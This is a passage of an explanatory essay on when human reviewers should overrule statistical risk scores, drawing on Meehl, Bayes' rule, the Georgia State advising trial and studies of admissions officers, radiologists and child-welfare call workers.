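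Giving the experts more information often made little difference. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's account of a study of 162 freshmen at the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk predicted their first-term grades with a formula using only their school rank and an aptitude test score. Counsellors predicted the same grades with those two numbers, several other tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student, and were no more accurate. An interview is a good chance to find the academic equivalent of a broken leg, but these took place before classes began, so they couldn't have uncovered an illness in October.

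Meehl warned that people see broken legs too often. At the end of the book he imagines an expert who says "This one is different", and replies that we should check how often the expert has been right when saying so. If the formula did better in those cases, we should ignore the expert. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) reports that in the few settings where researchers had let experts adjust a formula's predictions, the experts did worse than the formula alone, so their changes must have introduced more errors than they corrected.

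When Robyn Dawes worked on graduate admissions at the University of Oregon, his department planned to automatically reject applicants with low grades and test scores. In a trial year, he secretly passed on to the admissions committee any applicant below the cut-off who seemed to have a strength that the numbers missed. The committee didn't rate any of them highly enough to have a chance of getting in. Dawes and colleagues explain that for every applicant below the cut-off with a particular strength, there was one above it with a comparable strength.

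A tutor who learns that Student A is caring for a parent may think the case exceptional, without knowing how many other students with the same record are also caring for someone. The 68% risk is an average over all students with that record, including any who are carers.

The fact that every student is unique also isn't enough to outweigh the score. Grove and Meehl give the example of a patient who asks how many people die during an operation. Few patients would be happy with a doctor who refused to say because "You are unique". The patient should ignore the usual death rate only if the doctor knows something specific, such as that the patient is allergic to the anaesthetic.

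### Conditions for a justified override

Suppose that the university only wants an accurate forecast. An override is then justified if the fact is true, the model doesn't already take it into account, and it changes the student's chances enough to change the decision. The last two conditions follow from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

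new odds of failing = old odds × (share of failing students with the fact / share of passing students with the fact)

Both shares are among students with the same record. In the earlier glandular fever example, 60 of 100 such students failed, so the old odds of failing were 60/40, or 1.5. Of the 60 who failed, 6 had the fever (10%), as did 24 of the 40 who passed (60%). The new odds for a student who had the fever are 1.5 × 10/60 = 0.25, which is a 20% risk of failing.

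If a fact is equally common among the students who fail and those who pass, the fraction is 1 and the risk stays the same, however moving the story is. Suppose that 40 of every 100 students with Student A's record are carers, and that 27 of them fail, as do 41 of the other 60. The risk is about 68% in both groups. Caring has probably hurt these students' work, but it has also lowered their attendance, which the model already includes. A tutor who raised Student A's risk because of the caring would be counting it twice.

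The more confident the score, the stronger a fact must be to overturn it. A fact brings Student A's risk below 50% only if it is less than about half as common among failing students as among passing ones. To bring Professor Glotz's 90% chance of going to the movies below 50%, a fact would have to be less than one-ninth as common on Fridays when he goes as on Fridays when he stays home, a standard that a broken leg easily meets.

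How strong a fact must be to change the decision also depends on the threshold. If the university sends a friendly email to everyone with a risk above 10%, a fact would have to be about 19 times as common among passing students as among failing ones to take Student A off the list. Very few facts a tutor could learn would be that strong.

An override can also be justified when the forecast stays the same, because the decision may have a purpose other than prediction. A penalty for late work is meant to discourage avoidable lateness and to be fair to students who met the deadline. If Student A spent the week before the deadline in a hospital with the parent, the penalty does little for either purpose, even if the risk of failing is still 68%. A weaker fact, such as a cold that ended two weeks before the deadline, wouldn't justify an override.

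Recht's main criticism of Meehl is that a statistical rule wins almost by definition once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average success. The people affected by a decision, he argues, care more about their own case than about the average. His argument is a good reason not to treat a penalty as a forecasting problem, but it doesn't show that a reviewer's exceptions are good ones.

### How mistaken overrides cancel the gain

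In an invented group of 100 students, a model predicts whether each one will fail. The data lacks a decisive fact about 8 of them, and the model is correct for only 10% of such students. It is correct for 75% of the other 92. An override replaces the model's prediction with the opposite one.

| What the reviewer overrides | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors left among 100 students |
|---|---|---|---|
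| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 30.2 |
| The 8 decisive cases | 7.2 | 0.8 | 23.8 |
| Those 8 and 12 ordinary cases | 10.2 | 9.8 | 29.8 |

On average over many such groups, overriding the model in the 8 decisive cases removes a net 6.4 errors, about a fifth of the total. But if the reviewer also mistakes 12 ordinary students for exceptions, overriding the model for them adds a net 6 errors, because the model was right about 9 of the 12. The reviewer has then removed only 0.4 errors overall, despite finding every decisive case. One more such mistake would make the reviewer worse than the model.

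This also shows how sure a reviewer needs to be. Let t be the share of claimed exceptions that are real. The model is right about 10% of the real ones and 75% of the others, so overriding helps if

0.10 × t + 0.75 × (1 − t) < 0.5

which means that t must be above about 38%. The reviewer in the table just manages this, with 8 real exceptions out of 20. It may seem surprising that someone who is wrong about most exceptions can still be useful, but this depends on the model being fairly poor. If it were right about 90% of ordinary students, at least half of the exceptions would have to be real, and 8 mistaken overrides would cancel the whole gain.

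The damage from mistaken overrides also depends on which ordinary students they affect, and it is greatest where the model is most likely to be right. If the model had only a 55% chance of being right about each of the 12, overriding its predictions would add a net 1.2 errors instead of 6.

The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose instead that wrongly withdrawing a student is five times as bad as wrongly keeping one, and that every override keeps a student the university would otherwise have withdrawn. The 12 mistaken overrides would then do more good than harm, since preventing 3 wrongful withdrawals would outweigh wrongly keeping 9 students. But this wouldn't show that the reviewer had spotted anything. If errors are weighted this way, the university shouldn't withdraw anyone whose risk is below 83%. Raising the threshold would extend that leniency to every student, including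 those without a sympathetic reviewer.

A university could follow Meehl's advice and track how often each reviewer's overrides turn out to be right, but even 40 overrides would leave that rate uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way.

Dawes and colleagues recommend using expert knowledge to improve the model instead of overriding it. If tutors think a fact matters, an analyst can add it to the data and test whether it does. Predictions about patients in intensive care show how this might work. In one study, a doctor who had examined the patients made better predictions than APACHE-II, a scoring system based on a limited set of measurements. A later version, APACHE-III, was better than such judgements at predicting who would survive to leave the hospital. This approach works less well for rare facts because the analyst has few past cases to study, so a reviewer may still have to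 use judgement when a student has a rare illness.

### Iakovlev and Liang's model of fixed and tailored questions

Unlike a predictive model with fixed features, a tutor can ask one student about sleep and another about money. *The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024) uses a mathematical model to work out how much this flexibility is worth. It opens with the surgeon Atul Gawande's version of the broken-leg example.

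In the model, n yes-or-no facts, or "covariates", describe each person. Together they determine the person's "type", y, which is what an evaluator wants to estimate, such as how well a student will do:

y = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Standard covariates are facts that every evaluator sees, such as attendance and marks. Nonstandard covariates are all the other facts. An algorithm sees a large share of the nonstandard facts, but the same ones for everybody. A human sees a smaller share, but the facts can differ from person to person. Both estimate the outcome, y, by averaging it over everyone who matches on the facts they have seen.

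Iakovlev and Liang give the human the best possible conversation, one that uncovers whichever facts would help the person most. The value of context is the resulting gain over an evaluator who sees only the standard facts:

value of context = max over H of u(ŷ(H), y) − u(ŷ(∅), y)

- H is the set of nonstandard facts that come out in the conversation, up to the number that the human can take in.
- ŷ(H) is the estimate based on those facts and the standard ones.
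- ŷ(∅) is the estimate based on the standard facts alone.
- u is how good an estimate is for the person, for example how accurate it is.

One piece of context can greatly improve a prediction. Suppose y is c when x₁ and x₂ are the same and −c when they differ, and the standard data include x₁ but not x₂. If the two are equally likely to match or differ, someone who sees only x₁ has to estimate 0, while someone who also learns x₂ knows y exactly. Similarly, low attendance could be a bad sign in general but not for a student who has just recovered from an operation.

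The paper's main theorem is about what the person should expect before knowing how the facts fit together. It assumes that the person has no idea which nonstandard facts matter or in which direction, so swapping the facts' labels or their yes and no answers wouldn't change what the person believes. It also assumes that a longer list of facts can make their relationship to y more complicated but doesn't make y any easier to predict overall. Under these assumptions, the expected value of context shrinks to zero as the number of facts grows.

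More facts give more combinations to choose from, so it is easier to find a helpful one. But more facts also stay hidden, so the evaluator has to average over more kinds of people, and the average moves less.

Suppose there are 40 nonstandard facts and no standard ones, and a conversation can uncover any 20 of them. For each possible combination of all 40, a coin toss decides whether y is 0 or 1. There are about 600 billion ways to choose up to 20 facts. But after learning 20, the evaluator still has to average over the coin tosses for all 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of the other 20, and that average will be extremely close to 0.5. Even the choice of facts that raises the estimate most would, on average, raise it by less than 0.004.

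In this imaginary world, the meaning of every fact depends on all the others, so learning that a student is ill would tell you nothing useful unless you also knew almost everything else about the student.

A second theorem shows that people who want an accurate evaluation should prefer the algorithm to the human once there are enough facts. If the human has 10% of the facts and the algorithm has 90%, as few as 14 facts are enough, under mild conditions on how people value different evaluations. With 14 nonstandard facts and no standard ones, the human would have one fact and average over 8,192 combinations of the other 13, while the algorithm would have 12 and average over four combinations of the other two.

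The answer reverses for risk-averse people, such as a worker whose pay depends on the evaluation and who would hate a very low wage more than they would enjoy a very high one. They should prefer the human because the human knows less, which keeps the estimate closer to the average.

Iakovlev and Liang suggest that the results also apply to a conversation with ChatGPT. Someone who wants accuracy should prefer a model trained on many facts to a chatbot that uncovers only a few. So a language model that asks Student A good follow-up questions wouldn't necessarily make a better forecast.

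### When the theorem doesn't apply

Iakovlev and Liang describe two situations in which context can still be valuable. In one, only a few facts matter and the person can disclose them all. For example, if only ten nonstandard facts affect how well a job applicant would do, and an interview can cover them all, the applicant may gain a lot from the interview.

In the other case, the person already knows what a fact means. The paper's example is a patient who lived near Chernobyl during the nuclear disaster and knows that this increases the chance of thyroid disease. Mentioning it could change a doctor's estimate a lot, no matter how many other facts stay hidden. The theorem then implies that the patient shouldn't expect much more benefit from mentioning facts whose effects nobody knows.

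Professor Glotz's broken leg is an exception of this kind, since everyone knows that someone with a broken leg is unlikely to go to the movies. The theorem is therefore an objection to the vaguer hope that a long conversation is bound to turn up something important, not to Meehl's example.

The model also leaves out information that only a human can get, for instance because privacy rules keep it from the algorithm. In the example with 14 facts, the algorithm has nearly all the information the human could find, but a university's risk score may include nothing about illness or caring. The example is therefore no reason to prefer a risk score to a tutor who knows about the sick parent.

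The theorem about the value of context is more relevant. Iakovlev and Liang suggest it can also be read with the standard facts as an algorithm's existing inputs and the nonstandard facts as what a human could add. The expected gain from adding these nonstandard facts still vanishes unless one of the exceptions applies.

### Do illness and caring count as exceptions?

Iakovlev and Liang don't discuss students' circumstances, so what follows is an inference from their model. Whether one fact should outweigh the score seems to depend on whether the university is making a forecast or deciding on a penalty.

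Serious illness only partly fits this pattern when the task is forecasting. People often know whether it will raise or lower attendance: recovery should raise it, and chemotherapy should lower it. The size of the effect is much harder to guess, because it depends on the course, the student's savings, whether lecturers record their classes, and whether a friend shares notes. In this respect, the forecast is closer to the situation the theorem describes. The Fragile Families interviews are consistent with this, since the facts that seemed to matter were different in each family.

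Caring for a relative long-term is usually a weaker reason to change a forecast than a sudden illness, because it has often been affecting the student's attendance and marks for months. Student A's 68% should probably stand unless something is about to change, such as another relative taking over the care.

Penalties fit the exceptions better, because the university can set rules for which facts matter and what they mean. For a late essay, the relevant facts might be whether the student had a serious illness or caring duties, whether the problem came shortly before the deadline, and whether it left too little time to work. A tutor could cover these in a 20-minute conversation. Hundreds of other facts may affect the student's marks, but they have little to do with whether the lateness was avoidable. If the rules are clear and the tutor can confirm the facts, a student who was in intensive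 care on the day of the deadline is as clear a case as Professor Glotz.

Caring is often less clear-cut. If both of Student A's late assignments were due in weeks when the parent was in the hospital, the case for cancelling the penalties is strong. If the parent's health was the same all term and the other three assignments arrived on time, the tutor has to decide how much lateness 15 hours of caring a week should excuse, and tutors could reasonably disagree.

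## What advisers at Georgia State knew that the records did not

Studies of early warning systems rarely have data on what staff did after a flag appeared, but one at Georgia State University in Atlanta did. Over four years, a small group of advisers logged their contacts with about 500 students, sometimes with a note explaining what they had done. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) used these logs to look for signs that advisers acted on outside information and that students benefited. Two of the five authors work at the university. The advisers' role was to help students, so the study has little bearing on penalties.

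### The randomized trial

The logs come from a trial of an advising program called MAAPS (Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success), which began at 11 large public universities in the fall of 2016. The students had low family incomes, were the first in their families to go to college, or both. Half of them, chosen at random, got a specially assigned adviser, who regularly reviewed their degree plans, watched for alerts and contacted them if they seemed to be going off course. The other half got the usual advising, which typically meant busier advisers and less outreach.

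Schechtman and colleagues count 1,037 students in the trial at Georgia State, 520 of them in the MAAPS group. Five advisers worked with this group during the trial, three at a time. Commercial software predicted a risk level that advisers but not students could see, and people decided how to respond to it. In The EDU Ledger's *The Algorithm in the Advising Office*, Timothy Renick, who runs the university's student success institute, says that each of its more than 100,000 alerts a year goes first to the student's own adviser. The adviser then chooses between a phone call, a meeting, a text and a routine email.

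In *MAAPS Advising Experiment*, the trial's own evaluation, Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis (2023) compared the two groups after six years. They analysed 964 Georgia State students, after excluding some who turned out to be ineligible or opted out.

| Georgia State students | Usual advising | MAAPS advising |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated within six years | 61% | 68% |
| Graduated or still enrolled | 72% | 77% |
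| Black students who graduated | 55% | 70% |
| Other students who graduated | 68% | 69% |

The seven-point gain in graduation is statistically significant (p = 0.018), but a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 1 to 13 points. The difference in the second row isn't significant (p = 0.12), although Schechtman and colleagues write that the trial had positive effects on both graduation and persistence. They also report that after four years, the MAAPS students had a grade point average (GPA) 0.16 points higher on a four-point scale and had earned 6 more credits, about two courses. The six-year evaluation has no figures on GPA or credits because it used national data on enrollment and graduation.

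Almost all the gain in graduation was among Black students. Rossman and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because advisers had more contact with them. But the logs show only about 10% more interactions with Black students than with others, which seems too little to explain a gain of 15 points for Black students and 1 point for others.

The trial tested smaller caseloads, degree planning and alerts together, so a higher graduation rate doesn't show how much of the benefit, if any, came from what advisers learned by talking to students.

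### Expertly targeted action

An adviser can learn something private about a student, act on it and still do no good. Schechtman and colleagues therefore call an action "expertly targeted" only if it meets three conditions:

1. It is effective, meaning that it improves this student's chance of a good outcome.
2. It is targeted, meaning that outside information made the adviser more likely to take it.
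3. It is effective because it is targeted, meaning that it helps this student more than it would help someone with the same record but without the fact that the adviser learned.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. In symbols, it is:

P(Y = 1 | do(u, A = 1), x) − P(Y = 1 | do(u, A = 0), x) > P(Y = 1 | do(u′, A = 1), x) − P(Y = 1 | do(u′, A = 0), x)

- Y is 1 if the outcome is good, such as high marks that term.
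- A is 1 if the adviser takes the action and 0 if not.
- x is the student's record.
- u means that the outside fact is true of the student, and u′ that it isn't.
- "do" means that we imagine setting these values ourselves, instead of just finding students who already have them.

In the paper's example, which is based on a real case, a student has a medical condition that makes it impossible to walk long distances, so the adviser works out a schedule with classrooms close together. Suppose this raises the student's chance of high marks from 40% to 60%, but would raise the chance of an otherwise similar student without the medical condition only from 60% to 62%. The left side of the formula is then 20 points and the right side is 2, so the action meets the third condition. It meets the second if the adviser wouldn't have thought of it without hearing about the student's medical condition. Steering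 a student towards a course in which everyone gets an A+ would fail the third condition, because it would work just as well for anybody.

### Swapping the advisers' actions

The logs have no column for outside information, so the researchers couldn't check the definition directly. Instead, they adapted a test that Alur and colleagues had developed for doctors' predictions.

1. Take what the university knew about each student at enrollment: age, gender, high-school GPA, admission test scores, credits already earned and how much the family could be expected to pay. Race is left out, as it is from Georgia State's alerts, and there is no field for illness, disability or caring.
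2. Choose one of the 20 kinds of action on the advisers' checklist and one outcome, such as a GPA of at least 3.5 that term or enrolling again the next term.
3. Within each term, pair up students whose enrollment records are nearly the same. The researchers used 800 pairs for marks and 700 for enrolling again.
4. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the two students' actions but leave their outcomes alone.
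5. Repeat the tosses until there are 1,000 altered datasets.
6. In the real dataset and each altered one, count how often action and outcome fail to match.

If an adviser's action is unrelated to the outcome beyond what the records explain, the real dataset should look much like the altered ones. If the real dataset has fewer mismatches than almost all of them, the action predicts the outcome in a way the records can't account for. The researchers also ran each test in reverse, because advisers may well direct some kinds of help to students who are about to do badly. That made 40 tests for each outcome, so they corrected for multiple testing.

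Only pairs that differ in both action and outcome affect the result. For advice to schedule an appointment, 121 pairs did. In 76, the student who got the advice missed the 3.5 GPA and the other student reached it, and in 45 the reverse happened. Coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven in that direction only about three times in 1,000.

After the researchers had removed students with missing data, 424 remained. Five of the 20 kinds of action passed the test.

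| Action | What it predicted | Times taken | Pairs for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop or review the degree plan | GPA of 3.5 or more | 1,810 | 70 and 41 |
| Recommend a schedule | Enrolling the next term | 1,601 | 24 and 8 |
| Advise scheduling an appointment | GPA below 3.5 | 1,035 | 76 and 45 |
| Warn about progress towards the degree | GPA below 3.5 | 666 | 63 and 35 |
| Advise correcting the schedule | GPA below 3.5 | 503 | 55 and 32 |

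These five make up 5,615 of the 8,385 actions analyzed, or 67%. Schechtman and colleagues therefore estimate that two-thirds of the advisers' actions were "potentially expertly targeted".

### Why two-thirds is probably too high

Under a standard assumption (that opposite effects don't exactly cancel out), an expertly targeted action will produce the kind of link that the test detects. The word "potentially" matters because other things can produce the same link, and the paper proves that no one can tell from data on records, actions and outcomes alone which is responsible.

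The proof describes two imaginary worlds. Suppose each has 1,000 students with the same record. In the first world, 500 of them have a problem that only the adviser hears about. The adviser acts for all 500, and they all do well. The adviser also acts for 250 of the other students, and 125 of those do well. Nobody does well without the action. In the second world, there is no hidden problem. The adviser picks 750 students at random, and the action works for 625 of them.

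In both worlds, 625 students got the action and did well, 125 got it and did badly, and 250 didn't get it and did badly. An analyst with only these totals couldn't tell whether the adviser was an expert, as in the first world, or could be replaced by a lottery, as in the second.

Three of the five actions are linked to worse outcomes. Perhaps advisers found out who was in trouble and tried to help, or perhaps their advice did harm. The first explanation seems much more likely when the action was suggesting an appointment, but the test can't rule out the second.

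The two most common actions in the table are also the most routine, and they account for 61% of the 5,615. Advisers recommended a schedule to most students by default. In the 243 cases where their notes gave a reason, it was always that the student had asked to discuss the schedule. A student who asks about next term's classes probably intends to be there, so it isn't surprising that these students enrolled again. The estimate also counts every action of a given kind as potentially expert if that kind passes the test, including any that an adviser took out of habit.

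A bigger problem is that the researchers matched students on facts from enrollment and left out later marks, because the test isn't designed for data that changes from term to term. If two students arrived with the same high-school GPA and one then failed three courses, an adviser might see those marks on a screen and warn that student about progress. Software could do the same, yet the test would count the adviser's warning as evidence of outside information.

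Some of the results also depend on how the researchers analysed the data. When they added back students whose transfer status was missing, the results for warnings about progress and schedule corrections were no longer significant. The result for recommending a schedule was no longer significant when they left out the students of one adviser who had filled in the checklist inconsistently. Degree planning significantly predicted good marks when the GPA cut-off was 3.5, but not when it was higher or lower. Of the five, only the advice to schedule an appointment passed all these checks. None of the 20 adviser actions in the first year significantly predicted whether students had graduated by the fourth year.

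The true figure could be higher than two-thirds, because the test can miss rare actions. Advisers sent students to disability services twice, to a medical professional 9 times and to a professional counselor 28 times. No pair of students could affect the result for disability services, and only one pair could affect the result for medical referrals. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the test about the actions most closely connected with illness and disability, however well advisers chose them.

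### What the advisers wrote down

Schechtman and colleagues couldn't settle the question with the numbers, so they also read the advisers' notes, 1,594 of which remained after data cleaning. Some clearly describe outside information. One is about the student with the health condition, whose courses all had to be close together "so as to avoid walking too much". The note doesn't include how the student did afterwards. Another student had missed classes all term and, when the adviser finally met them, explained that they didn't have the books. A third was staying with friends and family because their mother had nowhere for them to live.

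Advisers also used what they heard to treat similar requests differently. One student was uncomfortable in a math course, wanted to take it in the summer and had already managed two summer classes. The adviser was happy for them to withdraw. Another wanted a "break" from math but needed more credits to stay on track, and the adviser pressed them to take the course. A rule based on the request alone would have given both students the same answer.

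Notes like these are good evidence that advisers sometimes used outside information, but they are much less useful for measuring how often it concerned illness or family difficulties. The study's main table counts the reasons advisers gave for seven kinds of action. Advisers cited low engagement 109 times, money problems that blocked registration 56 times, and problems with a course 29 times. The total for personal circumstances, which covers health, family hardship and transportation, is 8, under 3% of all the reasons in the table. The entries add up to 9 because the totals leave out degree planning.

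The largest category includes students who had no appointment, missed one or were standoffish when they came. It may contain little that only a person could know, because software can record a missed appointment. The category can also hide the kind of circumstance that the other category is meant to count. If Student A missed a meeting to take the parent to the hospital and the adviser wrote only "did not attend", the researchers would have had to count the absence as low engagement.

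The count of 8 is best read as a minimum, because notes were optional and most of them didn't explain the action. For example, advisers worked on degree plans in 2,384 meetings but gave a reason in only 6 notes. The researchers counted a reason only if the adviser explicitly connected it to the action. The table also leaves out schedule recommendations, so the student who couldn't walk far isn't among the 8. The researchers separately counted 81 cases in which advisers tailored a schedule to the student, though many involved placement tests or heavy course loads.

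Advisers may also have kept sensitive facts out of the notes on purpose. The true number of health and family problems that influenced them would be 8 or 9 if they wrote down all of them, but about 80 if they wrote down one in ten. The notes alone don't show which is closer.

The mix of topics recorded varied by adviser. The researchers counted 65 discussions of other nonacademic matters, a broad category that includes medical concerns, family and housing, but also clubs and commuting. One adviser accounted for 32 of these and another for 26, even though the second had recorded about three times as many discussions of scheduling as the first. Their students may have had different problems, or one adviser may have asked more about life outside class or been more willing to write the answers down.

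In a one-page abstract of the paper for a November 2025 conference, Schechtman and colleagues add that one advising style drew out more holistic information and was associated with better graduation rates, but they give no figures. Showing whether the style caused the better rates would require an experiment that randomly assigned students to advisers, which the full paper recommends for future studies.

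### Caseloads and the other ten universities

Across all 11 universities, 70% of students graduated in both the MAAPS group and the comparison group. None of the ten universities besides Georgia State had a significant gain in graduation or persistence after six years. At the University of California, Riverside, the share of students who had graduated or were still enrolled was five percentage points lower in the MAAPS group.

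With 11 universities, one might do well by luck. If the program had no effect anywhere, there would be roughly a one in ten chance that at least one would show a gain in graduation as convincing as Georgia State's. But Georgia State wasn't just any of the 11. It led the project, already had a central advising office and had been doing similar work for years. It also continued after the others stopped in 2019. (The evaluation mostly says that it ran the program for all six years, but in one place says that it ended in spring 2020.)

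Caseloads are one possible explanation for the difference. Georgia State had already cut its usual ratio from 700 students per adviser to 300, and MAAPS advisers had about 150. Other universities started with a similar target, but six of the 11 lost advisers or other staff by the end of the second year, which pushed caseloads well above it. The University Innovation Alliance, the group of universities that ran the trial, reports in *Proactive Advising* that three universities had significant results after three years, all with caseloads of 150. By the sixth year, only Georgia State still had a significant gain.

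A caseload of 150 students per adviser is expensive. The university in the earlier example has 4,000 flagged students, so it would need about 27 advisers instead of six.

Low caseloads also don't help if students never talk to the adviser. Eight universities kept each student's departmental adviser and added a MAAPS adviser, and students often preferred the one they already had. At four universities, between a third and half of the MAAPS students hadn't met their MAAPS adviser in person after two years, so the advisers had little chance to learn about those students' circumstances.

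Rossman and colleagues favor Georgia State's better alert tools and support systems as an explanation for part of its success. Its advisers didn't contact students more often than MAAPS advisers at the other universities. Some of those universities had no working alert system in the first half of the program, and others had systems in which advisers had to search through the data themselves. So the gain could have come as much from good software as from what advisers learned in conversation.

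Schechtman and colleagues did not have the risk levels that the advisers saw, which would help to separate these explanations. When a Georgia State adviser phoned a student, the researchers could not tell whether the software had prompted the call or had rated the student as safe. The Wisconsin researchers, by contrast, knew each pupil's risk label but not what staff did about it. The Georgia State logs show that advisers added their own knowledge to the software's information, but not whether students did better when an adviser disagreed with it.

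## Whether reviewers improve decisions when they overrule a score

To find out whether overruling a score helps, a researcher would ideally compare three decisions about the same students: one by the model alone, one by a person who hasn't seen the score, and one by a person who has. The researcher would also need to know which decision was right. The Georgia State logs don't allow this comparison. Two other studies in education each provide part of it, and experiments with house prices, X-rays and child-welfare calls provide some of the rest.

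### Teachers' forecasts and a model's

In 2013, Jim Soland compared tenth-grade teachers' predictions about their students with those of a statistical model. The data came from a national survey that followed American students from 1988 to 2000. The model used early warning indicators, which typically include grades, attendance and suspensions. Teachers also knew about students' attitudes and behavior.

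Soland reported in the education magazine Kappan in 2014 that teachers' predictions of which students would drop out were correct 89% of the time, and the model's were correct 88% of the time. What the teachers knew about students' attitudes and behavior helped explain their accuracy, but they were still only about as accurate as the model.

As with the Absence Forecast, these percentages are hard to interpret without the dropout rate, which the article doesn't give.

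Soland's original paper, quoted in Bowers and Zhou's *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Area Under the Curve (AUC)* (2019), found that the model predicted who would go to college more accurately than teachers did. The model also stayed accurate for students about whom teachers were unsure or disagreed, and a second opinion is most useful for those students.

The teachers didn't see the model's forecasts, so the study can't show what would have happened if they could have overruled the model. The result would depend on whether the teachers and the model made the same mistakes. Out of 1,000 students, the teachers would be wrong about 110 and the model about 120. If these were all different students, the two would disagree about 230 students, and a reviewer who always knew which forecast was right would make no mistakes. If the model was wrong about the same 110 students and 10 more, that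 reviewer would still be wrong about 110. Soland wrote in 2014 that no research in education had yet tried to combine the two kinds of forecast.

The teachers were also more likely to wrongly predict that minority students would drop out, while the model's mistakes about these students were more evenly balanced. For example, if each had been wrong about 12 of 100 minority students, the teachers might have wrongly expected 9 to drop out and missed 3 who did, while the model might have made 6 mistakes of each kind.

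A teacher's prediction can also help make itself true. If a teacher expects a student to leave and stops asking for missing homework, the student may become more likely to leave, and the prediction will count as correct if they do. Soland cites research finding that such effects are real but modest.

### Showing admissions officers one of two scores

Reviewers can correct a score's mistakes only if they sometimes disregard it. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested how much a score influenced admissions officers at a highly selective American university. Their experiment covered 19,545 applications in the 2022 admissions cycle.

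The researchers trained two models to predict whether the university would admit an applicant. Both used the same features, including school grades, essays and activities, but one learned from a single earlier year of applications and the other from two. They were about equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.87 and 0.88 in one test and 0.81 and 0.82 in another. Each model scored every applicant from 1 to 10, but the two scores differed for 73% of applicants.

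For each application, a random draw determined which of the two scores the officers saw, and they didn't know which model had produced it. They also had recommendation letters and school counselors' reports, which the models lacked. If the officers relied heavily on the score, an applicant with a 4 from one model and a 7 from the other would have had a better chance when the 7 came up. The researchers call this effect algorithmic sensitivity:

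AS = share admitted when officers see the higher score − share admitted when they see the lower score

Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, the estimate was 0.42 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 1.1. Bigger gaps between the two scores didn't consistently produce bigger effects.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the data rules out substantial sensitivity to the score. That is a little too strong for such a selective university. Only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so an effect of one percentage point would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The two scores were also about two points apart on average, so most applications don't show how officers respond to a very different score.

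The researchers acknowledge that the officers could have ignored the scores, or taken them seriously but disregarded small differences. The researchers still treat the scores as meaningful inputs to the decisions because applicants with higher scores were admitted more often. But the models had learned to predict admission from much of the same material that the officers read, so applicants with higher scores would be admitted more often even if no officer looked at a score.

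This experiment can't show whether the officers made good decisions, because there is no agreed standard for whom a university should admit. Its result would be the same whether the officers ignored a misleading score or a useful one.

### When the reviewer has facts that the model lacks

In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) asked 664 adults in the US to predict what houses in an unnamed town had sold for. Participants saw a model's prediction and eight facts about each house. To give participants an advantage over the model, the researchers withheld three of these facts from it: the quality of the materials and finish, the number of full bathrooms and the type of heating. This reduced the model's accuracy from 81% to 70%.

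Participants practiced on 12 houses and learned the real price after each prediction. They then predicted prices for another 12 without feedback. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, which differed in what they heard about the missing facts.

| What the researchers told participants | How much closer than the model's their predictions were, on average |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the missing facts | $17,466 |
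| Which facts were missing, once at the start | $15,560 |
| The same, with a reminder for every house | $20,226 |

All three groups were more accurate than the model, and the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant. Even without being told, participants learned to use the quality rating and the number of bathrooms to adjust the model's prediction. One wrote that they would predict a higher price than the model if the ratings were above 6, and a lower price if they were below.

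The single notice made inexperienced participants less accurate. Holstein and colleagues suggest that the notice may have made them trust the model less without teaching them how to use it. A university that tells tutors only that "the score doesn't include everything" could have the same problem.

The task was much easier than reviewing students. Participants had only eight facts, all true and neatly laid out, and 12 chances to learn from their mistakes. A tutor may wait months to find out whether a student passes, and if the university withdraws the student, nobody will know whether they would have passed. The paper also compares participants only with a model from which the researchers had removed useful facts, not with the version that had all eight. The full version would be a harder test, and a relevant one wherever an institution could add the missing data.

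Professional radiologists had a similar advantage in an experiment that Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) describe in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) reuses data from part of the experiment, and reports that 159 radiologists in that part each estimated the probability of disease for 60 chest X-rays. They assessed 15 with only the X-ray, 15 with an AI prediction as well, 15 with the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have, and 15 with both.

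The history improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the AI predictions didn't. This is the clearest evidence here that outside information helps, because the same radiologists worked with and without the history.

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists made two mistakes when they combined an AI's predictions with their own information. They gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its predictions as if they were independent of what they had seen for themselves. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate study of how people respond to AI recommendations, also finds that people give the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues think that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, each case should usually go to either a person or the AI alone, rather than to a person with the AI's help.

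### Catching a wrong score

A score can also be wrong because of a fault in the data. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied such a fault at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When somebody reports possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016, workers have seen a score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that a child will be placed outside the home or reported again. If the placement score is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

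For a while, the software wrongly set some of the model's inputs to zero. The researchers later recalculated the scores that workers should have seen. Their data covers 11,802 reports from before and after the launch, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

The workers caught many scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and around 30% of the others. The social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose score should have been higher and 15% of the others. This suggests that the call workers had picked out families who needed help, and weren't just being more cautious.

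The reviewers were worse at noticing scores that were too high. When the screen labelled an investigation mandatory, they investigated 66% of the time, and they still did so 57% of the time when the label was a mistake. At most lower scores, an inflated score made little difference to how often they investigated. For a university, failing to notice a risk score that is too high is the more worrying error, because it can lead to an unfair warning.

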